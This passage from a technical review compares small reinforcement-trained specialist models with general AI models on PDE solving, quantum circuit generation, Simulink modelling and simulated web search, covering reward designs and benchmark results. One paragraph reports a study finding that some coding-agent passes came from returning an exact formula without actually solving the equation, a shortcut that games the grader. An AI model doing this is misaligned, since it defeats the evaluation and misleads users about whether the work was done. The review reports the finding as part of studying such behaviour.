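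For pass@8, the evaluation compared each program with the reference, which a user with a new equation would not have. The user could check the residual, or run each program on finer grids to see whether its answers converge, but Cai and colleagues did not measure how often a user would pick a correct program this way.

### Rewarding programs only for running

To find out how much the accuracy reward contributes, Cai and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model once with validity (*V*) alone and once with *V* and the error factor. On the training equations, pass@1 was 0.58 with *V* alone and 0.71 with both. On the unseen equations, it was 0.03 with *V* alone and 0.10 with both.

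The neutron specialist lost nearly all of its gain when its reward became pass/fail, so 0.58 is surprisingly high. Imitation probably explains the score, because the model had already learned mostly sound numerical methods from the bank, and a program that ran was therefore often accurate. The experiment did not test the most natural pass/fail reward, which gives 1 for an error below 1% and 0 otherwise, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the reward being continuous and how much from its measuring accuracy at all.

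Pass/fail rewards can work in mechanics when answers are either right or wrong. Hage and Buehler (2026) used them to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems about loaded beams, with a symbolic solver as the verifier, and improved its pass@1 by two-thirds.

The residual factor made no visible difference on the training equations, where the model trained with all three factors scored 0.68. It may have helped on the unseen equations, where pass@8 was 0.57 with the factor and 0.33 without it, but those figures come from single runs.

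### Generalists that can run their code

A year earlier, Li, Marwah and colleagues (2025), in *CodePDE*, had tested 16 models with the feedback that Cai and colleagues withheld. When a program crashed, the model received the error message and could try again, up to four times. This doubled the share of programs that ran, from 41% to 84%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, they also measured what each kind of help added:

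| Help given to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Typical error over five equations |
|---|---|
| None | 14.9% |
| Debugging | 8.7% |
| Debugging and the best of 32 programs | 0.52% |
| The same, then revision of the best programs | 0.44% |

On Darcy flow, the error was 72% without help and 0.48% with help, the same as for a solver written by hand. The test data differ from those of Cai and colleagues, but the result shows that an older Claude model could solve this kind of equation.

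Most of the improvement came from choosing the best of 32 programs, which Li and colleagues did by comparing them with the reference solution. They also gave the model its error against the reference when asking for revisions. A user with a new problem has no reference solution. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) gives a better idea of how much ordinary feedback helps. GPT-5.4 had three attempts at each problem and received error messages or the stage of the test it had failed, but never the reference solution. Its success rate rose from 46.0% to 59.8% with one software library, from 38.0% to 43.7% with another and from 19.2% to 26.8% with a third. The feedback helped more with repairing code than with correcting a poor choice of method.

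With the same 14-point gain, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would still have trailed even the smallest specialist by a wide margin. How an agent uses the feedback also matters. In *AutoPDE*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 choose a numerical method before writing any code and then adjust it after short trial runs. It solved 54.5% of 191 problems this way, compared with 25.1% in a single attempt. A simple agent that could run code but had no such plan solved 22.0%.

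Newer general models do much better. *GPUPhysBench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol up to an hour to write, test and speed up each of 50 physics simulations for a graphics card. Both produced correct programs for all 50. The prompts specified the numerical method and the boundary treatment, so the models didn't have to choose a method or guess a convention.

In *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, Linghu and Wang (2026) tested coding agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on their 32 hardest-to-fake tasks, which have no exact formula for an answer. Some of these tasks involve diffusion through uneven material, which is closely related to Darcy flow. Each agent attempted each task twice, and all 128 attempts passed. Linghu and Wang also checked how each program got its answer. On other tasks, they had found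 that about one in ten passes by GPT-5.2 came from working out the exact formula from the problem data and returning it without solving the equation. All 128 programs solved their equations numerically.

Nobody seems to have tested these agents on the eight equations that Cai and colleagues used. The agents would probably erase most of the specialists' lead, but running code would not help with an unstated convention, because a program that treats the boundary differently from the reference produces no error message. Linghu and Wang found a clear example in their own benchmark, where part of the equation in one task had the wrong sign. Without the expected answer, GPT-5.6 Sol solved the equation as written, and the grader failed it both times. It passed after Linghu and Wang corrected the sign.

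## Quantum circuits checked by a quantum simulator

In *Quasar*, Yu, Uotila and colleagues (2025) trained QUASAR, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to write quantum circuits for optimization problems. At the first attempt, 99.31% of its circuits were valid, a higher share than for GPT-4o (May 2024), DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) or GPT-5 (August 2025). But a circuit can run without error and still be useless, and only 17% met the paper's standard for high quality. That was still well above the general models' results, though a method that used a conventional solver and no language model did much better than QUASAR.

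### What a circuit file contains

A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. It can be in a combination of 0 and 1, but measuring it gives one or the other, with probabilities that depend on the operations, called gates, that the circuit has applied. OpenQASM is a text format for listing these gates.

The *QUASAR* model card gives an example task, which is to find a vertex cover of a triangle. A vertex cover is a set of corners that touches every side, and the smallest one here has two corners. Each qubit stands for a corner, and a measured 1 puts that corner in the set. This invented file solves the problem:

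```
OPENQASM 3.0;
include "stdgates.inc";
qubit[3] q;
bit[3] c;
rx(pi) q[0];
rx(pi) q[1];
c = measure q;
```

The rx gate rotates a qubit by an angle. A rotation by π turns 0 into 1, so this circuit always selects the first two corners. If both angles are 0.1 instead, the file is still valid, but 99.5% of the time the circuit selects no corners, which is the worst possible answer.

A parser checks only the file's grammar, so it can't distinguish these two circuits. A simulator can, because it calculates the probability of each of the eight possible results. If each selected corner adds a penalty of 1 and each side with no selected corner adds 2, the best answer has a penalty of 2 and the empty set has a penalty of 6. The expectation value, which is the average penalty weighted by the probability of each result, is 2 for the circuit with angles of π and 5.99 for the one with angles of 0.1.

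Real circuits for these problems are longer, and nobody knows the right angles in advance. A conventional program therefore adjusts the angles, running the circuit after each change. The model is meant to supply a good layout and good starting angles.

### Four stages of reward

The training data came from Agent-Q, an earlier project by some of the same researchers. The data contains 13,914 circuits for 12 kinds of graph problem, with angles already tuned by a classical optimizer. Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on these circuits. They then trained it with GRPO, using 16 attempts per problem, which took 48 hours on 16 H100 graphics cards.

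The reward begins with syntax. If the parser rejects the file, the attempt scores −1 and the checking stops.

The second stage simulates the circuit and compares its output probabilities *p* with those of the reference circuit, *q*:

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{JS}(p, q)}{\log 2}}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The score is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have no results in common. Using the wrong number of qubits carries a penalty of up to 0.2.

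Similarity to the reference is an imperfect measure of quality. The triangle has three smallest covers, and a reference circuit might return each of them a third of the time. The circuit with angles of π always returns the same one, so it would score only 0.32 at this stage even though it is a perfect solution.

The third stage, which looks at the expectation value *E*, can rescue such a circuit:

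$$1 - \frac{E - E_{\min}}{E_{\max} - E_{\min}}$$

Here the circuit with angles of π scores 1 and the one with angles of 0.1 scores 0.004. Yu and colleagues calculate this score when a circuit's output is far from the reference.

Circuits that do well enough on either measure go to the fourth stage, where an optimizer adjusts the angles further. The reward rises with the quality of the final result and falls with the number of steps *n*, through a term 1/(1 + *n*). This stage measures whether a circuit is a good starting point for the optimizer. For example, an optimizer could correct the angles of 0.1 in the triangle circuit, but it would have nothing to adjust if the circuit had no rotation gates.

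(*Quasar* prints the expectation-value formula without subtracting it from 1, which would reward bad circuits. A 2026 paper from the same group has the version above, so this is probably a misprint.)

### Good circuits are much rarer than valid ones

Yu and colleagues tested the models on 580 problems. A circuit passes the expectation test if its expectation value is within 0.2 of the reference circuit's. It counts as high quality if its relative entropy against the reference, another measure of how much two distributions differ, is at most 0.1.

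| | Valid, one attempt | Expectation test, one attempt | High quality, one attempt | Expectation test, ten attempts | High quality, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.93% | 9.83% | 6.38% | 18.62% | 12.07% |
| GPT-5 | 87.07% | 10.00% | 6.90% | 27.07% | 16.55% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.83% | 12.24% | 10.00% | 26.38% | 16.38% |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning only | 84.48% | 19.84% | 12.41% | 27.59% | 18.96% |
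| Qwen3-4B, imitation only | 97.41% | 18.97% | 15.17% | 31.55% | 23.62% |
| QUASAR (both) | 99.31% | 22.41% | 17.24% | 33.10% | 27.24% |

The specialist's lead over the generalists is too large to be chance, but most of it comes from imitation. Adding reinforcement learning produced 12 more high-quality circuits out of 580 on the first attempt, and 20 more that passed the expectation test, but differences of this size could easily be chance.

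The high-quality score probably understates how useful the circuits are, because it has the same flaw as the second reward stage. The perfect triangle circuit, for example, would fail. The flaw also favours the specialist, which learned from thousands of circuits made the same way as the references. The expectation test is less affected, and the specialist leads on that test too.

The generalists received four example circuits in the prompt, and Yu and colleagues don't mention giving them a simulator or parser. The specialist doesn't seem to have had either tool during the test. In the public code for *Vista*, the group's follow-up project, the model writes its circuits before a separate program scores them. So the comparison is reasonably even on tools, but it doesn't show what a generalist could do with feedback from them.

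Feedback would probably help GPT-5. Its share of valid circuits rose only from 87% to 91% when it had ten attempts, whereas it would have come close to 100% if the failures were independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about one problem in ten, which suggests a repeated mistake that it might fix if it saw a parser's error message. Users could also choose the best of several valid circuits without knowing the answer, because they can calculate each circuit's expectation value and lower is better. With ten attempts and this selection, GPT-5 would pass the expectation test more often than the specialist does with one attempt.

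### A conventional solver does better

Yu and colleagues also compared their specialist model with WarmStartQAOAOptimizer, a baseline that uses no model. It runs a conventional solver on a simplified version of the problem and builds a quantum circuit from the solution. On a scale from 0 (the best possible expectation value) to 1 (the worst), the baseline's circuits averaged 0.007 and the specialist model's averaged 0.160. On 60 problems with more complicated cost functions, which suit the baseline less well, the baseline averaged 0.066 and the specialist model 0.236.

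The specialist did learn something about angles. When Yu and colleagues kept its circuits but replaced the angles with random ones, the average worsened from 0.16 to 0.36. Random angles are a common starting point in this field, so the specialist's angles are a real improvement. But the conventional method is the better choice for getting a good starting circuit for one of these problems.

Problems this small also don't require a quantum computer. The circuits have 8 to 16 qubits, and a laptop can check all 65,536 combinations of 16 yes-or-no choices almost instantly. The results are useful mainly as evidence about the training method.

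### Which rewards mattered

Rewarding only validity did not improve circuit quality. After this training, 99.13% of circuits were valid but only 14.66% were high quality, compared with 15.17% after imitation alone. The equation solvers trained this way were still accurate more than half the time, probably because imitation had already taught the equation-solving model mostly sound methods.

Leaving out the second stage did far more damage than leaving out any other. Only 66% of circuits were valid and only 5% passed the expectation test, well below the model's level before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues conclude that matching the reference distribution accounts for most of the quality. But lacking a useful signal shouldn't by itself make a model this much worse, so the remaining rewards must have trained it to produce worse circuits. If the sign error in the printed formula was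 also in the training code, it would explain some of the drop.

### Running cheap checks first

Parsing a file takes very little computation, while the fourth stage simulates the circuit repeatedly. Yu, Shi and colleagues therefore focused their next paper, *Vista* (2026), on the order of the checks. A circuit that fails to parse is not checked further. A circuit whose output is too far from the reference stops after the second stage, and only the most promising circuits reach the optimizer.

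Early stopping reduced the average checking time per training iteration from 8.20 to 4.63 seconds. In 60 seconds of checking, the training loop could complete about 13 iterations instead of 7. The model trained with early stopping scored better at every checking budget up to 60 seconds.

*Vista* can discard a good circuit because its output is unusual. In *Quasar*, such a circuit went on to the expectation check, which could show that it was good. The perfect triangle circuit, at 0.32, would be lost if the threshold were any higher. The better scores at equal budgets suggest that such losses are too rare to outweigh the saving from skipping the check, although those scores also depend on similarity to the reference.

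*Vista* should not count as a second success for small models. Its main scores are identical to QUASAR's, and its public code uses the checkpoint released as QUASAR. It describes GPT-4o, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 as "frontier LLM agents", but it reports the same scores for them as QUASAR, from the same four-example prompts. It adds a comparison with Verl-Tool, a general framework for training models with tools. Of the circuits Verl-Tool produced, 16.08% were high-quality, only about a point below the specialist.

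Yu and colleagues also ran tests on real quantum computers. *Generative AI for Quantum Circuits and Quantum Code* (Merilehto, 2026) had reviewed 13 systems and found that none reported such tests. On an IBM machine, the specialist's circuits gave answers about as good as those from the reference circuits and took roughly half as long to run. Shorter circuits are useful on today's hardware because errors build up as a circuit runs.

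### Newer generalists and other quantum tasks

GPT-5 appears to be the newest generalist with a published score on the QUASAR problems, so the comparison leaves out more than a year of newer models. It also includes no generalist that could run the parser and simulator.

*QAgent* (2025) divides the writing of OpenQASM programs among several agents, which can look up examples, use tools and revise their work. The underlying language model receives no further training. Merilehto puts the improvement at 71.6% over the same kind of model without this help. The figure comes from a different test, so it can't be applied to GPT-5's scores here, but it shows that testing a general model with only a plain prompt can greatly underestimate its ability.

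Two benchmarks cover other parts of quantum programming. *QASM-Eval* (2026) focuses on features of OpenQASM 3 that the QUASAR problems hardly use, such as timing and control of the pulses sent to the hardware. *Quantum Circuit Vision* (Liu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether agents can turn 132 circuit diagrams into working code, and records the cost. A high score on either would show that a generalist can write correct quantum code, but not that it can choose good angles for an optimization problem.

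### Simulation gets harder with every qubit

To simulate a general circuit exactly, a computer must store one complex number for every possible result, and *n* qubits have 2ⁿ results. At 16 bytes per number, the memory needed is:

| Qubits | Memory |
|---|---|
| 16 | 1 megabyte |
| 30 | 17 gigabytes |
| 40 | 18 terabytes |
| 50 | 18 petabytes |

Each extra qubit doubles the memory a simulator needs and at least doubles the work per gate. Checking that two circuits do the same thing for every input is harder. Merilehto points out that the memory for a full comparison grows as 4ⁿ for n qubits, which means about 69 gigabytes for 16 qubits. Some special families of circuits can be simulated much faster, but circuits with arbitrary rotation angles generally can't.

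The reward also depends on knowing the answer, because its third stage uses the lowest possible objective value, and finding that value is the same as solving the optimization problem. The dataset includes only problems that the researchers could simulate and whose angles the optimizer could tune successfully. A problem large enough to need a quantum computer would have no exact simulation, no reference distribution and probably no known lowest value.

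A real quantum computer could replace the simulator, but it returns noisy samples instead of exact probabilities, and it is expensive. IBM charges $96 a minute, according to *Vista*. Ten passes through QUASAR's training problems, with 16 attempts at each, would produce about 2.1 million circuits. Even at one second per circuit, running them all once would cost about $3.4 million. Training on large circuits would therefore have to use far fewer scored attempts, as would training on any design that is expensive to simulate.

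## Simulink models: from short benchmarks to engineering-grade work

SimuAgent, presented in January 2026, is an assistant for the engineering tool Simulink. Its developers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to build, edit and explain simulation models, and it narrowly beat GPT-4o on their own benchmark. The scoring has a weakness similar to that of Yu and colleagues, who scored quantum circuits partly by their similarity to a reference, which can mark down a perfect answer. In October 2026 another group published a benchmark that requires simulation models good enough for engineering work. The best of the six systems tested scored 42.86 out of 100, and SimuAgent was not among the six.

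### Blocks, lines and a shorter text form

Simulink is part of MATLAB, the technical computing software from MathWorks. An engineer places blocks such as a battery, a motor and a speed sensor on a diagram and connects them with lines. Simulink then calculates how every quantity changes over time.

A language model can read such a diagram as XML text, but the XML includes many details that don't affect the simulation, such as the zoom level and each block's position on the page. The XML for one cooling system model runs to more than 800 lines and about 20,000 tokens. It would have been too long for SimuAgent's training, which allowed sequences of at most 8,192 tokens.

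SimuAgent therefore uses a Python dictionary that lists only the blocks, their settings and their connections. This invented example doubles a sine wave and plots it:

```
{"Blocks": {"Wave": {"Type": "Sine Wave"},
            "Double": {"Type": "Gain", "Gain": "2"},
            "Plot": {"Type": "Scope"}},
 "Connections": [{"Src": "Wave/1", "Dst": "Double/1"},
                 {"Src": "Double/1", "Dst": "Plot/1"}]}
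```

An ordinary program converts the dictionary into MATLAB commands. The model can also look up blocks in Simulink's library. When asked to add a temperature sensor to the cooling system, SimuAgent searched for the block, read which of its ports carry heat and which carries the measurement, and connected it correctly. GPT-4o wrote MATLAB commands straight away and failed twice, once with a library path that doesn't exist and once with a connection that Simulink rejected.

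For larger systems, SimuAgent first calls a planning tool that divides the job into parts, such as a power source, a rectifier and a load. It builds one part at a time, and after each part it can revise the plan, continue or finish. Joining the parts can fail, as in one attempt at a transformer and rectifier where the final commands tried to connect a block named Diode_1 that Simulink could not find.

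### Training in two stages, with hints

The first stage of SimuAgent's training used systems of up to 12 blocks, and the second used larger ones and encouraged planning. The second stage also included 200 Simulink models without descriptions. SimuAgent had to summarise each one in words and then rebuild it from the summary, so nobody had to write tasks for these models. Skipping the first stage lowered the final score from 51.89% to 44.38%.

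Both stages used Reflection-GRPO, a variant of GRPO. Standard GRPO would make eight independent attempts at each problem. Reflection-GRPO makes four attempts first, and after a failure it shows the model the reference answer and asks for a short note on what probably went wrong, without revealing the answer. The other four attempts may have one of these notes in the prompt. The method then compares all eight rewards as one group.

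Adding notes makes it less likely that every attempt in a group fails. Suppose the model solves a problem 5% of the time, and a note raises that to 25%. Under a pass/fail reward, eight ordinary attempts would all fail 66% of the time. If four of them had notes, all eight would fail 26% of the time. The training program adds notes less often as training goes on, because the finished model must work without them.

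With standard GRPO, SimuAgent scored 48.84%, about three points lower. Adding a note every time lowered the score further, to 46.25%, perhaps because the model came to depend on the notes. The three-point difference is small, given that two of Ding and Do's neutron runs differed by almost eight points when only the random seed changed.

The reward for building a Simulink model depends on how similar the model is to a reference, whether it is complete and runs, and whether the tool calls worked. Removing the credit for format and tool use lowered the score by 5.67 points, far less than the 60 points the neutron specialist lost under a pass/fail reward. SimuAgent's base model already solved about a quarter of the problems before training, so fewer groups of attempts would have failed entirely.

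### A narrow lead over GPT-4o

The developers' benchmark, SimuBench, has 5,300 tasks, including 1,400 in the test set. Each task involves building a new model, changing an existing one, or answering a question, such as how many ammeters a circuit contains. The subjects range from textbook control problems to the British electricity transmission network.

The table gives success rates in per cent. GPT-4o is the version of 20 November 2024, reading XML.

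| Task | Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | SimuAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create, up to 12 blocks | 10.71 | 36.79 | 39.71 |
| Modify, up to 12 blocks | 38.71 | 67.29 | 64.93 |
| Questions, up to 12 blocks | 44.93 | 69.29 | 69.07 |
| Create, over 12 blocks | 1.57 | 8.50 | 11.71 |
| Modify, over 12 blocks | 19.79 | 42.29 | 43.43 |
| Questions, over 12 blocks | 20.07 | 46.21 | 54.50 |
| Overall | 26.57 | 50.45 | 51.89 |

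Training took SimuAgent from behind GPT-4o to 1.44 points ahead overall, a lead of about 20 tasks out of 1,400, which could easily be chance. Its only large lead, 8.3 points, is on questions about large systems. It leads by only 3.2 points on creating large systems, the hardest task and the one closest to an engineer's work, and still fails at it almost nine times in ten.

Even the large lead may be partly due to the text format. GPT-4o correctly answered 37.43% of the questions about large systems from a picture of the diagram and 46.21% from the XML, nearly nine points higher. The comparison does not include GPT-4o with the compact dictionary, the library search and the planner. These did not help the untrained Qwen model, which scored 25.29% with them, but a stronger model might have used them better. Retrieved documentation raised the untrained model's score to 33.70%.

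Doubling the specialist's size to 14 billion parameters raised its score by less than a point, to 52.78%, while a 3-billion-parameter version scored 38.69%. Of SimuAgent's failures, 34% came from wrong connections, 29% from choosing the wrong block and 7% from reaching the limit on text length.

### Transfer to Modelica and PSCAD

SimuAgent's developers also tried it on Modelica, a language that describes physical systems through equations, and PSCAD, which simulates electrical networks. Both kinds of model fit into the same dictionary of blocks and connections.

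| | Untrained | Trained only on SimuBench | With a little extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelica | 28.34% | 33.84% | 44.54% |
| PSCAD | 27.67% | 33.04% | 43.49% |

Without extra training, SimuAgent gained about 5.5 points on both Modelica and PSCAD, roughly a fifth of its gain on SimuBench. So some of the skill carries over, but most of it seems to be specific to Simulink. Extra training on 607 Modelica examples and 730 PSCAD examples added more than ten points on each tool.

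An engineer with a new tool would want to know whether training on Simulink first is worthwhile. This would require one more control, the original Qwen model trained on the same 607 or 730 examples. If that model also reached about 44%, the Simulink training would have contributed nothing.

### Models that have to meet requirements

A Simulink model can run and resemble a reference model but still be useless to an engineer. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 101 tasks in ten fields, including robotics, batteries and aerospace. Each task provides a written specification and requires a complete Simulink file, with a free choice of blocks and layout. Hidden tests then run the resulting Simulink model under about six conditions per task, such as a heavier load, a fault or a sudden change of input.

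One task is to model the electric drive of a car, including regenerative braking. The specification requires the model to calculate the car's speed from the forces on its mass, not play back a stored speed curve. The tests vary how hard the driver accelerates and brakes, and check whether the torque and speed respond correctly.

Each model must pass three gates before it gets any points. The agent has to deliver a file, and the file has to load, compile and run. The third gate, called engineering qualification, requires that the necessary functions are present, that the necessary signal paths connect and that the model produces valid outputs in the tests. Failure at any gate means a score of zero. A model that passes all three receives

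$$S = \prod_d v_d^{\,w_d}$$

where *v*_d is its score from 0 to 100 on dimension *d* and the weights *w*_d add up to 1. There are up to six dimensions: accuracy, output quality, physical mechanism, control, robustness and dynamic response.

Multiplying the scores prevents good results in some areas from masking a serious fault in another. Claude Opus 4.8's model of the electric drive scored 78.25 for mechanism, 71.88 for control and at least 99.9 on everything else, for a total of 88.03. If control had scored zero, the total would have been zero, whereas a weighted average would still have been about 75.

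| Agent system | Score | File delivered | Runs | Qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.86 | 94.72% | 86.47% | 76.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.72 | 98.68% | 94.72% | 75.58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.40 | 97.03% | 88.12% | 61.39% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 25.01 | 89.77% | 80.86% | 53.80% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.98 | 96.04% | 48.18% | 13.20% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.60 | 30.36% | 13.53% | 6.27% |

The scores are averages over three attempts at every task. Claude Opus 4.8 (released in May 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scored too close together to separate. About a fifth of the Simulink models that GPT-5.5 built and that ran did not qualify, so a test that checked only whether they ran would have overstated its performance. The reference models scored 96.01, which shows that the requirements can be met. Two engineers rated 30 of the Simulink models without seeing the scores, and their rankings agreed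 closely with the benchmark's.

Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored zero in six of the ten fields and below 6 in the others. It is about four times the size of SimuAgent but had no training on Simulink tasks, so its scores don't measure what a small model could do with training. About 70% of its attempts ended without a file. Training might reduce these failures, since the untrained equation solvers also produced few valid programs and training corrected most of that. Of Qwen's 303 attempts, 19 produced qualifying Simulink models. These averaged 49.5 for accuracy, compared with 62.3 for Claude's qualifying models, although the 19 probably came from the easier tasks.

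### Similarity to a reference, and access to the simulator

Zhang and colleagues criticise SimuBench for relying on similarity to a reference, and checked how well similarity predicts quality. Experts sorted 95 Simulink models built by Claude by how closely their structure followed the reference. Among the qualifying models, the closest group averaged 59.80 and the most different group 61.20. A model of a robot arm with a structure much like its reference qualified but scored zero, while a model of a wheel loader with a very different structure scored 85.10.

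Similarity has some value as a measure, but it is too loose to identify good engineering. With failures at the gate counted as zeros, the most similar group scored highest, at 52.13, compared with 42.37 for the least similar, though that group had only 13 models. SimuAgent's reward included similarity, so training may have taught it to reproduce familiar structures rather than equally good alternatives.

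The generalists' access to Simulink also changed between the two studies. In April 2026, MathWorks introduced the *Simulink Agentic Toolkit*, a set of official tools that let coding agents such as Claude Code read, edit, check and test Simulink models. All six systems in SimuVerity could build a model through MATLAB's own tools, simulate it and correct it before submitting it.

Zhang and colleagues took ten tasks on which Claude Opus 4.8 had done well and removed only its ability to run simulations. Its average score fell from 78.46 to 7.88, partly because only 53% of its attempts produced a file. In the printed SimuBench examples, GPT-4o worked without feedback from Simulink, so its scores may understate what it could have done with that feedback.

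### Why the two results can't be ranked

SimuAgent's 51.89% and Claude's 42.86 measure different things. SimuAgent's figure is the share of tasks it got right, and well over half of those tasks involve modifying a Simulink model or answering a question. Claude's is an average of graded scores on tasks that all require building a new Simulink model. Zhang and colleagues discuss SimuAgent as earlier work but did not run it, and SimuAgent's developers did not compare it with any generalist newer than GPT-4o.

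Training brought a 7-billion-parameter model level with a late-2024 generalist on short Simulink tasks. On much harder tasks, generalists from spring 2026 met only part of the requirements. The current SimuAgent would probably do badly on these harder tasks, because it created only 11.71% of the larger SimuBench systems correctly. That result is little evidence of how a small model would do after training on engineering requirements.

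Both benchmarks are public, so someone could rank the two systems by running SimuAgent on SimuVerity and Claude Opus 4.8 on SimuBench. But testing the claim about specialists would require a new small model trained for the harder task.

### An experiment that would settle it

Xue, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *OceanCoder* with OrcaFlex, a program that simulates moorings, pipelines and lifting operations at sea. They trained Qwen3-8B to write complete OrcaFlex programs and accepted a program only if its inputs, analysis and results all met the engineering requirements. In one test, a program lowered a 65-tonne load to the seabed without any error message, but it had changed the properties of the line. The load touched down 0.93 seconds off the correct time, outside the tolerance of 0.01 seconds.

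The base model solved none of the 665 test tasks. Training it to imitate 12,000 checked examples raised its score to 46.77%, and GRPO raised it to 51.43%, ahead of ChatGPT-6 Sol. Every model had one attempt at each task and no feedback from the simulator. That lead is hard to interpret because Claude's score in SimuVerity fell sharply without simulation. More than half of the test tasks were also familiar procedures with only the numbers changed.

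A fairer comparison comes from circuit design. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SLIC*, trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B to adjust amplifier circuits and gave GPT-6 Astra the same number of turns with the simulator:

| | Trained 4B model | GPT-6 Astra | Classical optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar circuits, four turns | 74.9% | 67.1% | 43.4% |
| Familiar circuits, eight turns | 87.1% | 90.6% | 61.6% |
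| New circuits, eight turns | 72.6% | 86.2% | 31.8% |

The specialist led when simulations were scarce, but the generalist overtook it with more turns and on unfamiliar circuits. The specialist's result on unfamiliar circuits comes from a second version, which did best on them of the specialist versions. Reporting only one of these rows would have been misleading.

The 101 SimuVerity tasks should be kept for testing, so the specialist would need new training tasks of the same kind. One way to create them is to vary the numbers in existing cases while keeping related quantities consistent, as Xue and colleagues did to produce 12,000 examples from 120 expert-made cases. Some engineering fields should be left out of training to test whether the specialist can work in a field it was not trained on.

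The reward would need to give partial credit. Without it, if a language model passes the qualification gate as rarely as Qwen3.8-27B does, at least 60% of groups of eight attempts would contain no qualifying Simulink model, and every attempt in those groups would score zero. OceanCoder's reward avoids much of this by giving 0.1 to a program that passes the code checks, 0.4 to one that also runs and delivers its files, and 1 only to one that meets every requirement. A Simulink reward could likewise rise at each gate and then follow the SimuVerity score.

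In the test, the specialist, its base model before specialist training, Claude Opus 4.8 and a leading generalist of late 2026 should all have the same Simulink tools and the same limit on simulations, and results should be reported at several limits. The baseline without a language model could return the Simulink model from the training set whose specification is most similar to the new one. The specialist should be trained with several random seeds.

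Scoring would take the most time. Each visit to a training problem would take around 47 simulations (eight attempts with about six simulations each), and Zhang and colleagues warn that running the tests in Simulink can be slow. But training may not need many visits. Xue and colleagues used only 150 problems for reinforcement learning, visited each three times and made four attempts per visit, or 1,800 programs in all.

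## Simulated search and software tools: does the skill carry over to real ones?

Xue and colleagues trained and tested their model with OrcaFlex. Engineers use this simulator in their own work, so the skill doesn't need to carry over to another tool. For web search engines and company software, researchers often train on an imitation, because practising on the real tool is slow and expensive, and a careless attempt can alter real records. The specialised model then has to work with the real tool, which contains more than the imitation, changes over time and sometimes breaks.

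On 1 December 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released DR-Tulu2-4B, a 4-billion-parameter research agent that moved from simulated to real search tools with no measurable loss. It answers questions by searching, reading and searching again. Chen, Faria and colleagues trained it entirely on local copies of search environments for the general web, finance and science, as they describe in *DR Tulu 2*.

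### Building a local copy of the web

The DR-Anything system starts from a collection of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as names, facts or documents that users have clicked on. It uses these to build the questions, the checks on the answers and the library that the model will search.

In an invented example, a research agent starts with a seed, the name of a company that makes pumps, and explores a collection of financial filings. It reads that the company sold its valve business for $40 million, then finds in the buyer's filings that $10 million of the price was later written off. From these notes the agent writes a question (what share of the price did the buyer write off?) and a checker that holds the answer, 25%. The model in training is given only the question and has to find both filings itself.

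A library containing only the filings would make the search too easy. DR-Anything therefore predicts which queries a model is likely to try, sends them to the real web once and stores the pages returned. A local retriever, a program that ranks the stored pages against each query, then replaces the search engine. A search for the valve business may now return press releases and articles about other valve makers as well as the filings.

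A program can easily compare a percentage with the stored answer. Answers that draw together many scientific papers are harder to check, and usually a language model has to apply the grading criteria. The language model's checks are probably looser than those possible with McStas or a quantum simulator.

### Results on the live web

Chen and colleagues compared training in simulation with training on the live web, and tested both resulting models on the live web:

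| | Untrained | Trained on the live web | Trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the live web | 27.5% | 35.4% | 38.2% |
| Search fees for training | | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Average wait for searches, per attempt | | 186 s | 0.8 s |

A change of random seed alone might produce a lead of 2.8 points, so the safe conclusion is that training on the copy did no harm. Training on the copy is clearly cheaper, because DR-Anything uses paid live searches only while building the environment, and a second training run on the same copy adds no search fees.

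Speed may matter more than the fees. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* puts a single training run at roughly 10 million searches. At 300 searches a second, the limit Ai2 assumes for a commercial service, these would take more than nine hours, and adding graphics cards would not shorten that. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes Ai2's earlier agent, which had 8 billion parameters and trained with live Google searches, at about $5,000 a run. Local search let the new agent practise on longer tasks, with up to 150 tool calls per attempt, whereas some earlier open agents trained with as few as 10.

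### Nearly level with a model 100 times larger

The finished model learned by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating a stronger model. Training raised its average over ten research benchmarks from 30.8 to 49.3, according to Le Fil IA's *DR Tulu 2* (2026), a summary of the release. Chen and colleagues report that this is within 0.9 points of Qwen3.5-397B, an open generalist from 2026 with nearly 100 times as many parameters. Training closed about 95% of the original gap between the two models. The strongest earlier open research agent, the 30-billion-parameter Tongyi DeepResearch, averaged 39.6.

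This is one of the best results for a small model so far, but Chen and colleagues include only open models in their chart of accuracy and cost and in their headline comparisons. Closed generalists would probably do much better. On BrowseComp-Plus, where agents search a fixed set of documents, GPT-5 (August 2025) reached 70.1% with a strong retriever, while DR-Tulu2-4B scored 53.1%, although it may have used a different retriever. Alibaba also had a newer generation than Qwen3.5, since Zhang and colleagues had already tested Qwen3.8 models on Simulink tasks in October.

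The specialist also has plenty of room to improve. It answers 44.6% of questions on BrowseComp (a test of finding obscure facts on the web), 57.8% on a financial search benchmark and 39.0% on a scientific research benchmark.

The search skill carried over well from one subject to another. Chen and colleagues trained the model in one environment after another, and adding science and finance also improved its scores on benchmarks outside those fields. Cai and colleagues' specialised models, by contrast, mostly failed on unseen equations, probably because a new equation can require a new numerical method, while a question about a new subject still requires the same cycle of searching and reading.

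### When the first call fails

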